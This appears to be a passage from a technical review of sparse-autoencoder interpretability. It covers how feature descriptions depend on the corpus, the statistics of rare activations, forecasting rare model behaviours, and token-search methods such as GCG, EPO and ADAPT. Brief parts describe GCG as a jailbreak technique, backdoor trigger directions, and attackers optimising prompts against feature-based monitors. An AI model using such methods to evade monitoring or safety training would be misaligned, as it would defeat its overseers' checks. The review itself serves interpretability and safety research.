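Other studies describe features whose meaning does seem to depend on the text. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an SAE feature with 45 examples on Neuronpedia, most of them centred on the English word "the". When the researchers tested the model's whole vocabulary in short, controlled contexts, 22 tokens activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. Based on these tokens and related words in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, the researchers hypothesize that the feature represents expressions of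 location. They chose this case to illustrate their method.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features for Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

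To test this, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one feature of a pair while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. For the 11 pairs that responded best to this steering, the judge answered "unclear" in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

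Features that fire on one token in ten seem to mark whatever the current text is about, so their meaning changes from document to document even within one corpus. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that each feature has a single, very abstract meaning that nobody has recognized. There is no particular reason to expect rare features, which fire far less often, to behave this way.

There is also some evidence that a feature's meaning can stay the same when the corpus changes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of Anthropic's 2024 study, reports that SAE features learned entirely from text also respond to images. It also describes a feature for security vulnerabilities that responded both to general discussion of them and to code that contained one. Anthropic's researchers call these observations very preliminary.

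*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports contrary evidence from image networks. A vision-language model judged whether the labels of the most active SAE features fitted each image. The labels fitted unfamiliar kinds of images less well than familiar ones, and the gap was larger in later layers.

An informal forum post, *low resourced languages get jailbroken more can saes explain*, reports that one SAE feature predicts refusal in English but non-refusal in Japanese. The feature could still have the same meaning in both languages. For example, it could represent harmful requests, which the model might refuse only in English.

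The evidence on SAE features is limited. None of these studies takes a description written from one corpus, tests it on several others, and compares the results with those from a second sample of the original corpus. That would be the most direct way to measure how much a change of corpus matters.

### When the training corpus changes

All these experiments keep the features fixed and change the text or images that researchers run through the model. Changing the SAE's training corpus produces different features. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained one SAE on web text from the Pile and another on chat logs, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each.

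In the chat SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction fired mostly at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, the closest feature often fired on harmful words such as "bomb". The researchers suspect that the Pile SAE learned the more general concept because harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful requests are rare.

A feature for harmful words and a feature for harmful requests would be easy to confuse on chat logs, because harmful words and harmful requests mostly occur together there. News articles about bombings would separate the two features, because they contain harmful words but not harmful requests. The experiment used only one SAE per corpus, so some of the difference may come from the random seed.

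### The same problem with image labels

Image research provides clearer evidence that the choice of dataset affects a feature's description. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that classifies scenes. They used NetDissect, which compares a neuron's activations with the labelled objects in a set of images and picks the best match. They ran it once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal.

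Of the 123 neurons labelled using both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other neurons received similar labels, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

The researchers checked whether a neuron could respond to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses. A neuron's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below 0.04, the method's standard cut-off. But some of the winning labels also fitted poorly: "pool table" won on ADE20k with a score of 0.069, on a scale that goes up to 1. When every available label is a poor match, a small change in the images can easily change which one scores highest.

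Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. A method that has to choose from the dataset's labels will probably choose "dog" more often with Pascal, whatever the neuron responds to.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same dependence in directions computed from labelled images. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one direction from each of two datasets. Both directions usually separated images with the concept from images without it, but the average cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1. Anyone who derives a direction by comparing two sets of texts should therefore recompute it with texts from another source before searching for inputs that activate it.

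### A check to run

Researchers checking a feature's description should search at least three corpora that differ in topic and style, such as web pages, code and chat logs. One of them should be close to the model's or the SAE's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues make a similar recommendation for image networks. Each search should cover the same number of tokens and use the same window length, because a larger corpus usually has a higher peak activation.

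Splitting each corpus in half and searching the halves separately shows how much the lists of activating inputs vary within a corpus. If the lists from two halves of the web pages differ as much as the lists from web pages and code, the change of corpus is not the main reason the web and code lists differ.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a more thorough way to measure sampling noise. They create 100 new datasets by drawing from the original with replacement, label the neuron on each, and collect labels, starting with the most common, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a neuron is labeled "dog" in 60 runs and "fur" in 36, the set is {dog, fur}. This can't replace a second corpus, because every new dataset contains only items from the original. If the neuron also responds to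 horses but the original has none, no run will show this.

The check also needs a control with random directions. For an SAE feature, a fair control is a random direction with a threshold that makes it fire about as often as the feature does. Readers should see a mix of lists for features, lists for random directions and sets of random passages, without knowing which is which. Where possible, they should not know the name of the corpus either, though Bolukbasi and colleagues did not hide it. If readers find themes as often for random directions as for features, a theme is not evidence that a feature means anything.

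When a language model writes and scores the feature descriptions, an SAE trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, can serve as a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the features of these SAEs scored similarly to features from trained models. A good score on several corpora therefore does not show that the model has learned the concept.

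The next step is to test the description drawn from each corpus on the other corpora. A feature described as "questions about songs" should not fire on novels. If it fires strongly when a character takes a key out of his pocket, the description is wrong or incomplete.

Finally, it helps to compare activation values, because the top example in a ranked list may still be weak. Suppose an SAE feature has a threshold of 1.6 and reaches 6 to 7 on questions about songs but only 1.8 to 2.1 on sentences about pockets. "Questions about songs" then better describes what activates it strongly, but the sentences about pockets still exceed the threshold and would set off an alarm tied to the feature.

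Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of corpora, and 38 percent of the ranges overlapped. When the ranges overlap, as they do for the toy neuron (2.8 to 3.0 for songs, 2.7 to 2.9 for bags and pockets), the descriptions from the two corpora are equally well supported. The neuron may respond to both topics, or to something they share that no reader has noticed, or it may have no meaning that a person could state. The activations alone cannot show which of these is true.

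In the other 62 percent of comparisons, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other. Even this may only mean that the higher-scoring corpus was larger or contained more unusual sentences. Combining the corpora into one large, varied collection would hide the lower-scoring corpus's pattern from the researcher, because none of its sentences would be in the top ten.

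## How much text is enough to catch a rare activation

Even a varied corpus can be too small to contain a rare activation. Short calculations show how likely a scan is to miss a rare feature, and how common a feature could be even if it never fired during the scan.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a feature fires on any given token with probability p, independently of all the other tokens. The chance that it stays silent on one token is 1 − p, so the chance that it stays silent on all N tokens of a corpus is

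(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

The approximation is very accurate when p is small. It depends only on pN, the average number of firings in a corpus of that size.

A feature with p = 10⁻⁸ fires on average once per hundred million tokens. In a ten-million-token scan, pN is 0.1, so the chance of seeing no firings is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. A 50 percent chance of seeing at least one firing requires about 69 million tokens. A 95 percent chance requires about 300 million, because e^(−pN) falls to 0.05 when pN is about 3.

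One firing is rarely enough to describe a feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), for example, studied only features with at least 15 activating samples in two million tokens. To have a 95 percent chance of firing at least 15 times in that much text, a feature has to average about 22 firings, or one per 91,000 tokens. The feature with p = 10⁻⁸ would need about 2.2 billion tokens for the same chance.

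### What an empty scan rules out

Usually the researcher doesn't know p and has only the result of the scan. If the feature never fired, we can ask how large p could be before an empty scan became implausible. Setting the chance of silence to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N.

If a feature never fires in a scan of N tokens, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for its firing rate p is about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. After an empty scan of ten million tokens, the feature could still fire on as many as three tokens in ten million. At that rate, it would fire 300,000 times in a trillion tokens of use.

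| Tokens scanned | Chance of at least one firing if p = 10⁻⁸ | 95% bound on p after no firings | Firings the bound allows in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 10 million | 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 300,000 |
| 100 million | 63% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |
| 300 million | 95% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3,000 |

The true rate may be far below this upper bound, or even zero. The bound rises to about 4.7/N if the feature fires once and 6.3/N if it fires twice.

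To be 95 percent confident that a feature will fire less than once, on average, over some period of use, we would have to scan three times as much text as the model processes in that period and find no firings. This is infeasible for a large service. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google of roughly 10¹⁵ tokens a month for its Gemini models. At that rate, the models process ten million tokens in about a fortieth of a second, and a feature at the 95 percent upper bound for a ten-million-token scan would fire 300 million times a month.

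Dorman and colleagues study rare outputs rather than activations, but they face the same difficulty. If an event is rare enough, counting its occurrences in an ordinary sample will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. They instead use importance sampling, which draws samples where the event is common and then reweights them.

The bound needs adjusting when a scan covers a whole dictionary. If 1,000 features each fire three times per ten million tokens on average, about 50 of them will be silent in a ten-million-token scan by chance. To get one bound that holds for 1,000 silent features at once, a researcher should replace the 3 with ln(1,000/0.05), or 9.9. The upper bound on each feature's firing rate then rises from three in ten million tokens to about one in a million.

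### Firings come in clusters

So far we have treated tokens as independent, but a feature that fires once in a document often fires there again. A long Manx description of the sea might activate the tide feature fifty times, while thousands of other documents don't activate it at all.

A rare feature is much easier to miss when its activations cluster in a few documents. Suppose it fires on one token in a hundred million on average, but always fifty times in the same document. Activating documents then appear only once every five billion tokens on average. A ten-million-token scan has a 0.2 percent chance of including one, compared with 10 percent if the activations were spread out, and a 95 percent chance requires 15 billion tokens instead of 300 million.

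Counting documents is safer. The ten million tokens that De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched came from 11,809 documents, averaging about 850 tokens each. A scan of that corpus that found no activations would give an upper bound of 3/11,809, or about one in 4,000, on the share of documents that activate the feature. A trillion tokens would be about 1.2 billion documents of that length and, under that bound, up to about 300,000 of them could activate the feature.

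The token count also gave 300,000 because it effectively assumes one firing per activating document. If each activating document contained fifty firings, the same bound would allow 15 million firings. An empty scan gives no information about how many firings an activating document would contain, so a claim about documents is easier to defend than a claim about tokens.

Documents aren't fully independent either, since some are copies of others and one forum may supply hundreds of pages in the same format. If a corpus has many pages from each site, counting sites instead of documents gives a more cautious bound.

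Processing the same text more than once, for example in overlapping windows, does not increase the sample size N. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that the eight workers training their SAE with 2,097,152 features accidentally all read the same documents, so the SAE was trained on about 125 million different tokens eight times instead of a billion tokens once. If a search had the same fault, the true bound would be eight times looser than one calculated from the total token count.

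### Kinds of input not yet seen

A scan can miss some kinds of text that activate a feature, even if the feature fires often. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much the scan missed. To use it, the researcher takes a random sample of the documents in which the feature fires and sorts them into kinds.

Here is an invented sample of 200 documents for the tide feature.

| Kind of document | Examples |
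|---|---|
| Harbour timetables | 74 |
| Surfing forecasts | 51 |
| School lessons about the moon | 33 |
| Fishing advice | 18 |
| Coastal flood warnings | 9 |
| Tidal power stations | 5 |
| Two other kinds, seen twice each | 4 |
| Six other kinds, seen once each | 6 |
| Total | 200 |

The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of examples:

unseen share ≈ n₁/n = 6/200 = 3 percent.

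So about 3 percent of the documents that activate the feature should belong to kinds that are not in the table.

This works because we can remove each document from the sample in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. It does for most documents, such as the harbour timetables, but not for the six that are the only examples of their kind. A removed document is therefore of a new kind 6 times out of 200, and the next document from the corpus should be new about as often.

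If kind i makes up a share qᵢ of the activating documents, the expected share of activating documents whose kind is still unseen after n examples is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^n over all kinds. The expected value of n₁/n is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1). Corresponding terms differ by one factor of 1 − qᵢ, which is close to 1 for the rare kinds that matter here.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six such kinds. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be 6 percent. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing 3 percent is one kind of document or a hundred, or what those documents are about. If the feature fires in one document in a thousand, the unseen kinds together make up about one document in 33,000.

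The answer also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the documents. The estimate is 100 percent if every document counts as its own kind, and zero if they all go into one broad category such as "the sea". The researcher should therefore choose the categories before counting, and choose them on practical grounds. For example, someone writing a description of the feature might treat two documents as the same kind if one description would cover both.

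A list of top-activating examples is unsuitable for estimating the unseen share, because it isn't a random sample of the documents that activate the feature. For instance, the strongest examples may nearly all be harbour timetables, which would make the unseen share look smaller than it is.

Good–Turing can also be applied to a dictionary by treating each feature as a kind and each firing as an example. Suppose 64 features fire on every token, and 10,000 features fire exactly once in ten million tokens. Those tokens produce 640 million firings, so the features that never fired should account for about one firing in 64,000. Even if 15 percent of a dictionary is silent, as Paulo and colleagues found on their web text, the silent features may account for only a tiny part of its activity on that kind of text, though knowing this doesn't help someone find one of them.

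### How the highest activation grows

When a feature does fire, a researcher may want to know how much higher its activation would go with more text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured something similar. They took activations from 486 positions in held-out documents and, for each one, searched for the window with the highest centred cosine to it. They repeated the search on four corpora, each containing the one before it.

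| Tokens searched | Average best cosine | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 0.497 | – |
| 2.5 million | 0.522 | 0.025 |
| 5 million | 0.546 | 0.024 |
| 10 million | 0.572 | 0.026 |

We would expect steady gains like these if the number of windows above a given score halves every time the score rises by 0.025. A window that scores 0.1 higher would then be 16 times rarer, so finding one would take 16 times as much text.

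For the same activations, the best of eight texts from the researchers' trained generator averaged 0.822, which is 0.250 above the best corpus window. At 0.0251 per doubling, corpus search would need about ten more doublings to catch up:

10 million × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10 billion tokens.

This estimate only extrapolates a trend that covers three doublings. De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched at most ten million tokens for this comparison, and they decline to extrapolate a crossing point. Uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 6 to 18 billion tokens. If the scores have the tail of a normal distribution, the gains shrink slowly as the corpus grows, and the estimate from the same measurements is nearer 40 billion. Three doublings are too few to tell these cases apart. The steady trend can't continue forever, because the cosine would exceed its maximum of 1 after about 17 more doublings.

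Scanning ten billion tokens with overlapping windows would take about 900 GPU-hours at the speed of the original search, which is expensive but possible. A corpus search might therefore still find a better match, at least for activations that come from ordinary web text.

Searching more text does not help with every target, and averages hide this. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also searched for text matching the directions in their backdoors, using up to ten million separate spans of 32 tokens. One direction in each backdoor detects the trigger, in these cases an ordinary word such as "violin". As the search grew from 1.25 million to ten million spans, the share of the 16 best-matching spans that contained the trigger rose from 38 to 49 percent. Another direction makes the model produce the backdoor's fixed list of words. For that direction, the share containing any of those words was 3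 percent in the smallest search and 2 percent in the largest.

Eight times as much text helped with the triggers but made no clear difference for the outputs. Before running a larger scan, a researcher can check whether more text is likely to help by plotting the results for a quarter, half and all of the corpus. If the results are flat, another doubling is unlikely to help much.

### Forecasting from the largest values

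Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base a forecasting method on this kind of growth, though they study what a model writes rather than its activations. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even when it is so small that every sampled answer looks safe. They use the largest probabilities in a small test to predict the largest one in a much bigger set of queries.

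The method has four steps:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and record what share S of the test queries scored at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Find the score at which S = 1/n. This is the forecast for the highest score among n queries, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The published formula has a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the equation for the line.)

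Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest score is −2.0 (a probability of 0.06 percent) and the tenth highest is −2.5 (0.0005 percent). If the line passes through both points, every tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the highest score. The forecast for 100,000 queries is then −1.0 (6.6 percent), so a failure that looked negligible in testing becomes a real concern at that scale.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used small samples to make forecasts for larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across four models, with samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000, 72 percent were that close.

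The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

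Another of their tests is closer to the problem of a feature that never fires. They set a threshold that no query in the small test had crossed, and forecast what fraction of all queries would cross it. Their forecasts were off by an average of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six or seven, while forecasts from the bell curve were off by three to four orders of magnitude.

Something similar could work for activations if the scan saved the values below the firing threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.6 and never fires in 10,000 documents. Its highest value in any document is 1.2, and the tenth highest is 0.9. If every tenfold increase in documents adds 0.3, the highest value will reach 1.6 at about 215,000 documents. The rule of three, which ignores everything below the threshold, would only put the rate below one document in 3,300.

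Jones and colleagues did not test their method on activations, so we don't know how accurate such a forecast would be. It could be very inaccurate if the values just below the threshold have a different cause from the real firings. Directions overlap, so a tide feature may reach 1.2 on text about rivers or rhythms, and how often that happens may have little to do with how often people write about tides in Manx. The backdoor that responds to "SEP code 864" would be even harder to forecast, since web pages without SEP codes would provide little evidence of it.

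Using only ten values also makes the forecast depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. When Jones and colleagues averaged their threshold forecasts over many random test sets, the error fell by about half. In another experiment, comparing two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so for larger extrapolations. The largest jump they tested was a factor of 1,000, whereas going from ten million tokens to a trillion is a factor of 100,000.

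### Enough text to learn the feature

An SAE must learn a feature before anyone can search for inputs that activate it, and learning it also takes text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on three language models. They used 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared these SAEs with ones trained on 500 million.

Five million tokens were nearly enough for the SAEs to reconstruct the model's activations. SAEs trained on that many tokens preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than those trained on 500 million, and at 25 million there was hardly any difference.

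Learning the same features took much more. An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. The researchers paired the features of each small-data SAE with those of the large one, using the encoder directions and then, separately, the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7. These are the shares for Gemma 2 2B, with two of the SAE designs:

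| Training tokens | Features shared with the 500-million-token SAE, BatchTopK design | Features shared, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The looser test, which only requires both pairings to agree on the partner, gives 67 percent for the BatchTopK SAE even at 5 million tokens. But a feature and its partner can have quite different meanings. In one ReLU example, a feature for medical words such as "cancer" had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

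It is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the amount of text. Two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens from different random seeds would not match perfectly either. The length of training may matter too. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once, but with their batch size of 2,048, these can't both be true. If they used each activation once, the 5-million-token SAE had about 2,400 updates and the full one about 244,000, so some features may have failed to match because training stopped early.

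Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has learned a rare feature. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred million would fire about five times in 500 million training tokens. It contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so an SAE can score well without learning it.

### When future text is different

All these calculations assume that future text resembles the corpus. The rule of three gives a bound for text from the same source, and Good–Turing estimates what the corpus has missed from that source. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that their test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number.

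The bound can be wrong if even a small share of the text in use is of a kind the corpus lacks. Suppose a feature never fires in ten million tokens of web pages, but error logs, which the corpus does not contain, make up 2 percent of the text the model receives in use. If the feature fires on one log token in 10,000, it will fire two million times in a trillion tokens, well above the ceiling of 300,000 from the web scan. If the feature also never fired in another billion tokens of web pages, the ceiling would fall even further below the true count.

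A small sample of the missing text would help much more. In 200,000 tokens of error logs, this feature would fire about 20 times. If it never fired, the rule of three would put its rate on logs at no more than 1.5 in 100,000 tokens. Logs make up only 2 percent of the total, so they could then add at most 300,000 firings per trillion tokens. Listing the kinds of text a model will receive and scanning some of each is therefore worthwhile, even if some samples are small.

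Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecasts as real queries arrive. This helps more with ordinary users, though their requests can change over time, than with people trying to cause the behaviour, who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. If an attacker tries a thousand versions of a prompt and keeps the one that works best, the feature's firing rate on web pages is a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success.

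## Synthesizing text that activates a feature

An attacker who tries a thousand prompts and keeps the best one is doing a crude form of token search. A generator has to be trained first, but after that it doesn't need a new search for every feature.

### One round of token search

Most token searches build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to bypass chatbots' safety training. To study a feature, researchers use the same procedure but maximize the feature's activation instead of the attack's objective.

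Suppose we start with the prompt "the boat left early", which gives our tide feature an activation of 0.4 on the last token. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one of the four tokens. Running the model on all of them would take too long, so GCG uses a gradient to estimate which swaps will increase the activation.

To get this gradient, we treat each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer. We multiply because the lookup that models normally use has no gradient. One backward pass through the model then shows how fast the activation would rise if we slightly increased the entry for any token at any position.

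Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position. The estimated gain from a swap at that position is

(E_new − E_old) · g,

where E_new and E_old are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. In a toy model with two numbers per embedding, let g = (1, 2) at the last position, and let "early" have the embedding (0.2, −0.1).

| Replacement for "early" | Embedding | Estimated gain | Activation when the model runs the new prompt |
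|---|---|---|---|
| tide | (0.9, 1.2) | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| moon | (0.5, 0.8) | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| harbour | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| soup | (−0.6, 0.1) | −0.4 | not tried |

The program runs the model on the three swaps with the best estimates to measure their exact activations. "Tide" had the best estimate, but "the boat left harbour" has the highest activation, so the program keeps that prompt and computes new gradients for the next round. The estimates are unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap replaces the whole embedding.

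A real search does this on a larger scale. It typically takes the 512 tokens with the best gradients at each position, randomly draws dozens or hundreds of swaps from them, and repeats the round 50 to 300 times.

It is safer to optimize an SAE feature's value before the threshold is applied, because below the threshold the output is always zero, which leaves no gradient to guide the search.

The program should also convert each candidate to text and back to tokens. Some sequences come back different because the model's tokenizer splits the text another way, so nobody could produce the original sequence by typing. De Schamphelaere and colleagues reject such candidates during the search.

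### EPO and the price of fluency

GCG has no reason to prefer readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, deal with this by subtracting a penalty for improbable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), scores a prompt t as

L(t) = f(t) − λ × C(t),

where f(t) is the feature's activation and C(t) is the prompt's mean cross-entropy per token under a language model. Cross-entropy is low when the model finds each token likely given the ones before it. The weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency.

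The best λ varies between features, and researchers can't know it in advance, so EPO uses several at once. These four prompts come from one run on a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B. We can calculate their scores for three values of λ from the activations and perplexities that Thompson and colleagues report.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
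| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 3.21 | −0.43 | −3.32 | −32.2 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | 1.93 | −1.10 | **−31.4** |
| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.30 | **−0.98** | −33.7 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | **3.85** | −2.76 | −68.9 |

A different prompt scores best at each λ. Replacing the final full stop with "m" adds 2.4 to the activation and hardly affects fluency, but raising the activation from 2.66 to 4.59 takes text that nobody would write. For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as plausible natural text.

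EPO keeps one prompt for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 variants of every prompt with gradient-guided swaps and scores all 256 exactly. For each λ, it then keeps the best variant, whichever prompt it came from. A useful word from an unreadable prompt can therefore spread to the more fluent ones.

Every 30 rounds, EPO also discards all but one of the prompts and rebuilds the set from the one it kept. This makes the results worse at first, but they are usually much better within ten rounds. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

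A larger model can compute the cross-entropy if it uses the same tokens as the model under study. Thompson and colleagues found that this makes the prompts easier to understand but the search slower.

### Prompts that beat the dataset

Thompson and colleagues' main example is a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if". They ran EPO 60 times and compared its prompts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, typical of real text, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the dataset examples. Less fluent prompts produced much higher activations, up to 10.16.

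Some of the strong prompts combined several phrases that each activate the neuron, such as "ie example, if". Others contained misspellings, including "exmaple" and "For exampl,". A researcher might find the misspellings in a large enough corpus, but would be very unlikely to find some of the combinations. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which ordinary sentences would not show because they contain only one such phrase.

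Prompts found this way often contain words that have no effect on the activation. To see which tokens matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how much the activation could fall. For one neuron in layer 3, only the last few tokens had much influence, so readers can learn little about what activates it from the beginning of its prompts.

They also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile on random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. EPO's best prompts aligned the model's activations with these directions more strongly than the best corpus text did. But when only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 counted, the corpus did slightly better. EPO's advantage on random directions therefore came from text unlike the corpus, while its advantage on the "example" neuron held even among fairly natural text.

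EPO also works on SAE features. The first attempt on a GPT-2 Small feature that responds to text about legalization produced a mostly readable prompt, which activated the feature more strongly than anything in about three million tokens of dataset text. That is a small corpus, and a larger one might well contain text that activates it even more.

### ADAPT

ADAPT, from Cardoso and colleagues, starts from better prompts than GCG and keeps several searches apart, so that one early success doesn't take over.

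Beam search builds text token by token, keeping only the best partial versions. BEAST, a 2024 attack method by Sadasivan and colleagues, applies it to prompts without using gradients. It adds tokens that the model considers likely, scores each extended prompt, and keeps the best. ADAPT does the same starting from thousands of single tokens, but it also inserts tokens in the middle. It measures the activation on the last token, so if it only added tokens at the end, a search for a feature for the word "tide" would tend to produce "tide tide tide" when a better opening might have raised the activation further.

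The best prompts from this stage go into three separate groups, and ADAPT then runs 25 rounds of changes:

1. It picks one of two kinds of change with equal probability. One is a gradient-guided swap, as in GCG. The other replaces a token with one that the model predicts at that position, which needs no gradient.
2. It makes 32 variants of each prompt and measures their activations and cross-entropy.
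3. Each group keeps two places for its own best prompts, so no group can disappear.
4. The remaining places go to the variants that most improve on their group's previous best, with a limit on how many places one group can take.

ADAPT increases the weight of its fluency penalty along an S-shaped curve, λₜ = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s(t − t_mid))), which is small in early rounds and reaches half its maximum at round t_mid. The penalty can also apply only to cross-entropy above a chosen limit. With a limit of 6 and a weight of 2, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 7.5 loses 3 points and one with 5.5 loses nothing.

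A token search can also target two features at once. Cardoso and colleagues combined the activations a and b as (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, which strongly favours prompts that activate both. Activations of 3 and 3 score 3,072, while 8 and 0 score 8. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet". A corpus search for the same pair would need text that mentions both. The method didn't work for some pairs, especially when each feature fired only on its own narrow set of words.

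### Comparing the searches

In 2025, Graham and colleagues built ContextBench, a benchmark for this kind of search. According to Cardoso and colleagues, it includes 102 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they fire, how many different concepts activate them, and whether they fire on single tokens or across longer passages.

ContextBench also includes two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically uses a large language model to generate variations on the current prompts, and adds them to the search. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations and uses a second model, LLaDA, to rewrite the text around them. LLaDA can use the words on both sides of a gap. For example, if the feature activates most strongly on "neap" and "ebb", the rewritten prompt might be a normal sentence about neap tides and the ebb. The new context may change the activation, so it has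 to be measured again.

To choose a larger set by the same three properties, Cardoso and colleagues needed measures that a program could calculate. For locality, they divided a passage's highest activation by the sum of its activations. A passage with activations of 6, 0 and 0 scores 1, and one with 3, 2 and 1 scores 0.5. For diversity, they divided the number of different tokens on which a feature's top examples peak by the number of examples.

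They took 81 features from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, 486 in total. That is three features per layer for each of the 27 combinations of low, medium and high values. They write four, but that would give 108 features per layer. Each percentage below is the share of features on which the first method reached a higher activation than the second.

| Method | Against GCG | Against beam search (BEAST) | Against EPO |
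|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

ADAPT did better in most of its comparisons, but GCG did better on almost 30% of features, so running both and keeping whichever prompt activates the feature more would beat ADAPT alone on some features. Among the older methods, GCG was the strongest in early layers, while beam search was slightly ahead of it in the last ones. GCG and beam search tended to fail on different features, which helps explain why ADAPT gains from combining them.

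Cardoso and colleagues also calculated an activation ratio, which divides the activation of the best synthesized prompt by that of the strongest dataset example. A ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the feature more strongly than any dataset example. ADAPT had the highest average ratio, or tied for it, in every layer. But an average can hide many failures, since a few prompts with ratios of 2 can offset others near zero. The dataset examples came from Neuronpedia's fairly small scans, so a larger search might still find an example that activates the feature more strongly than a prompt with a ratio slightly above 1.

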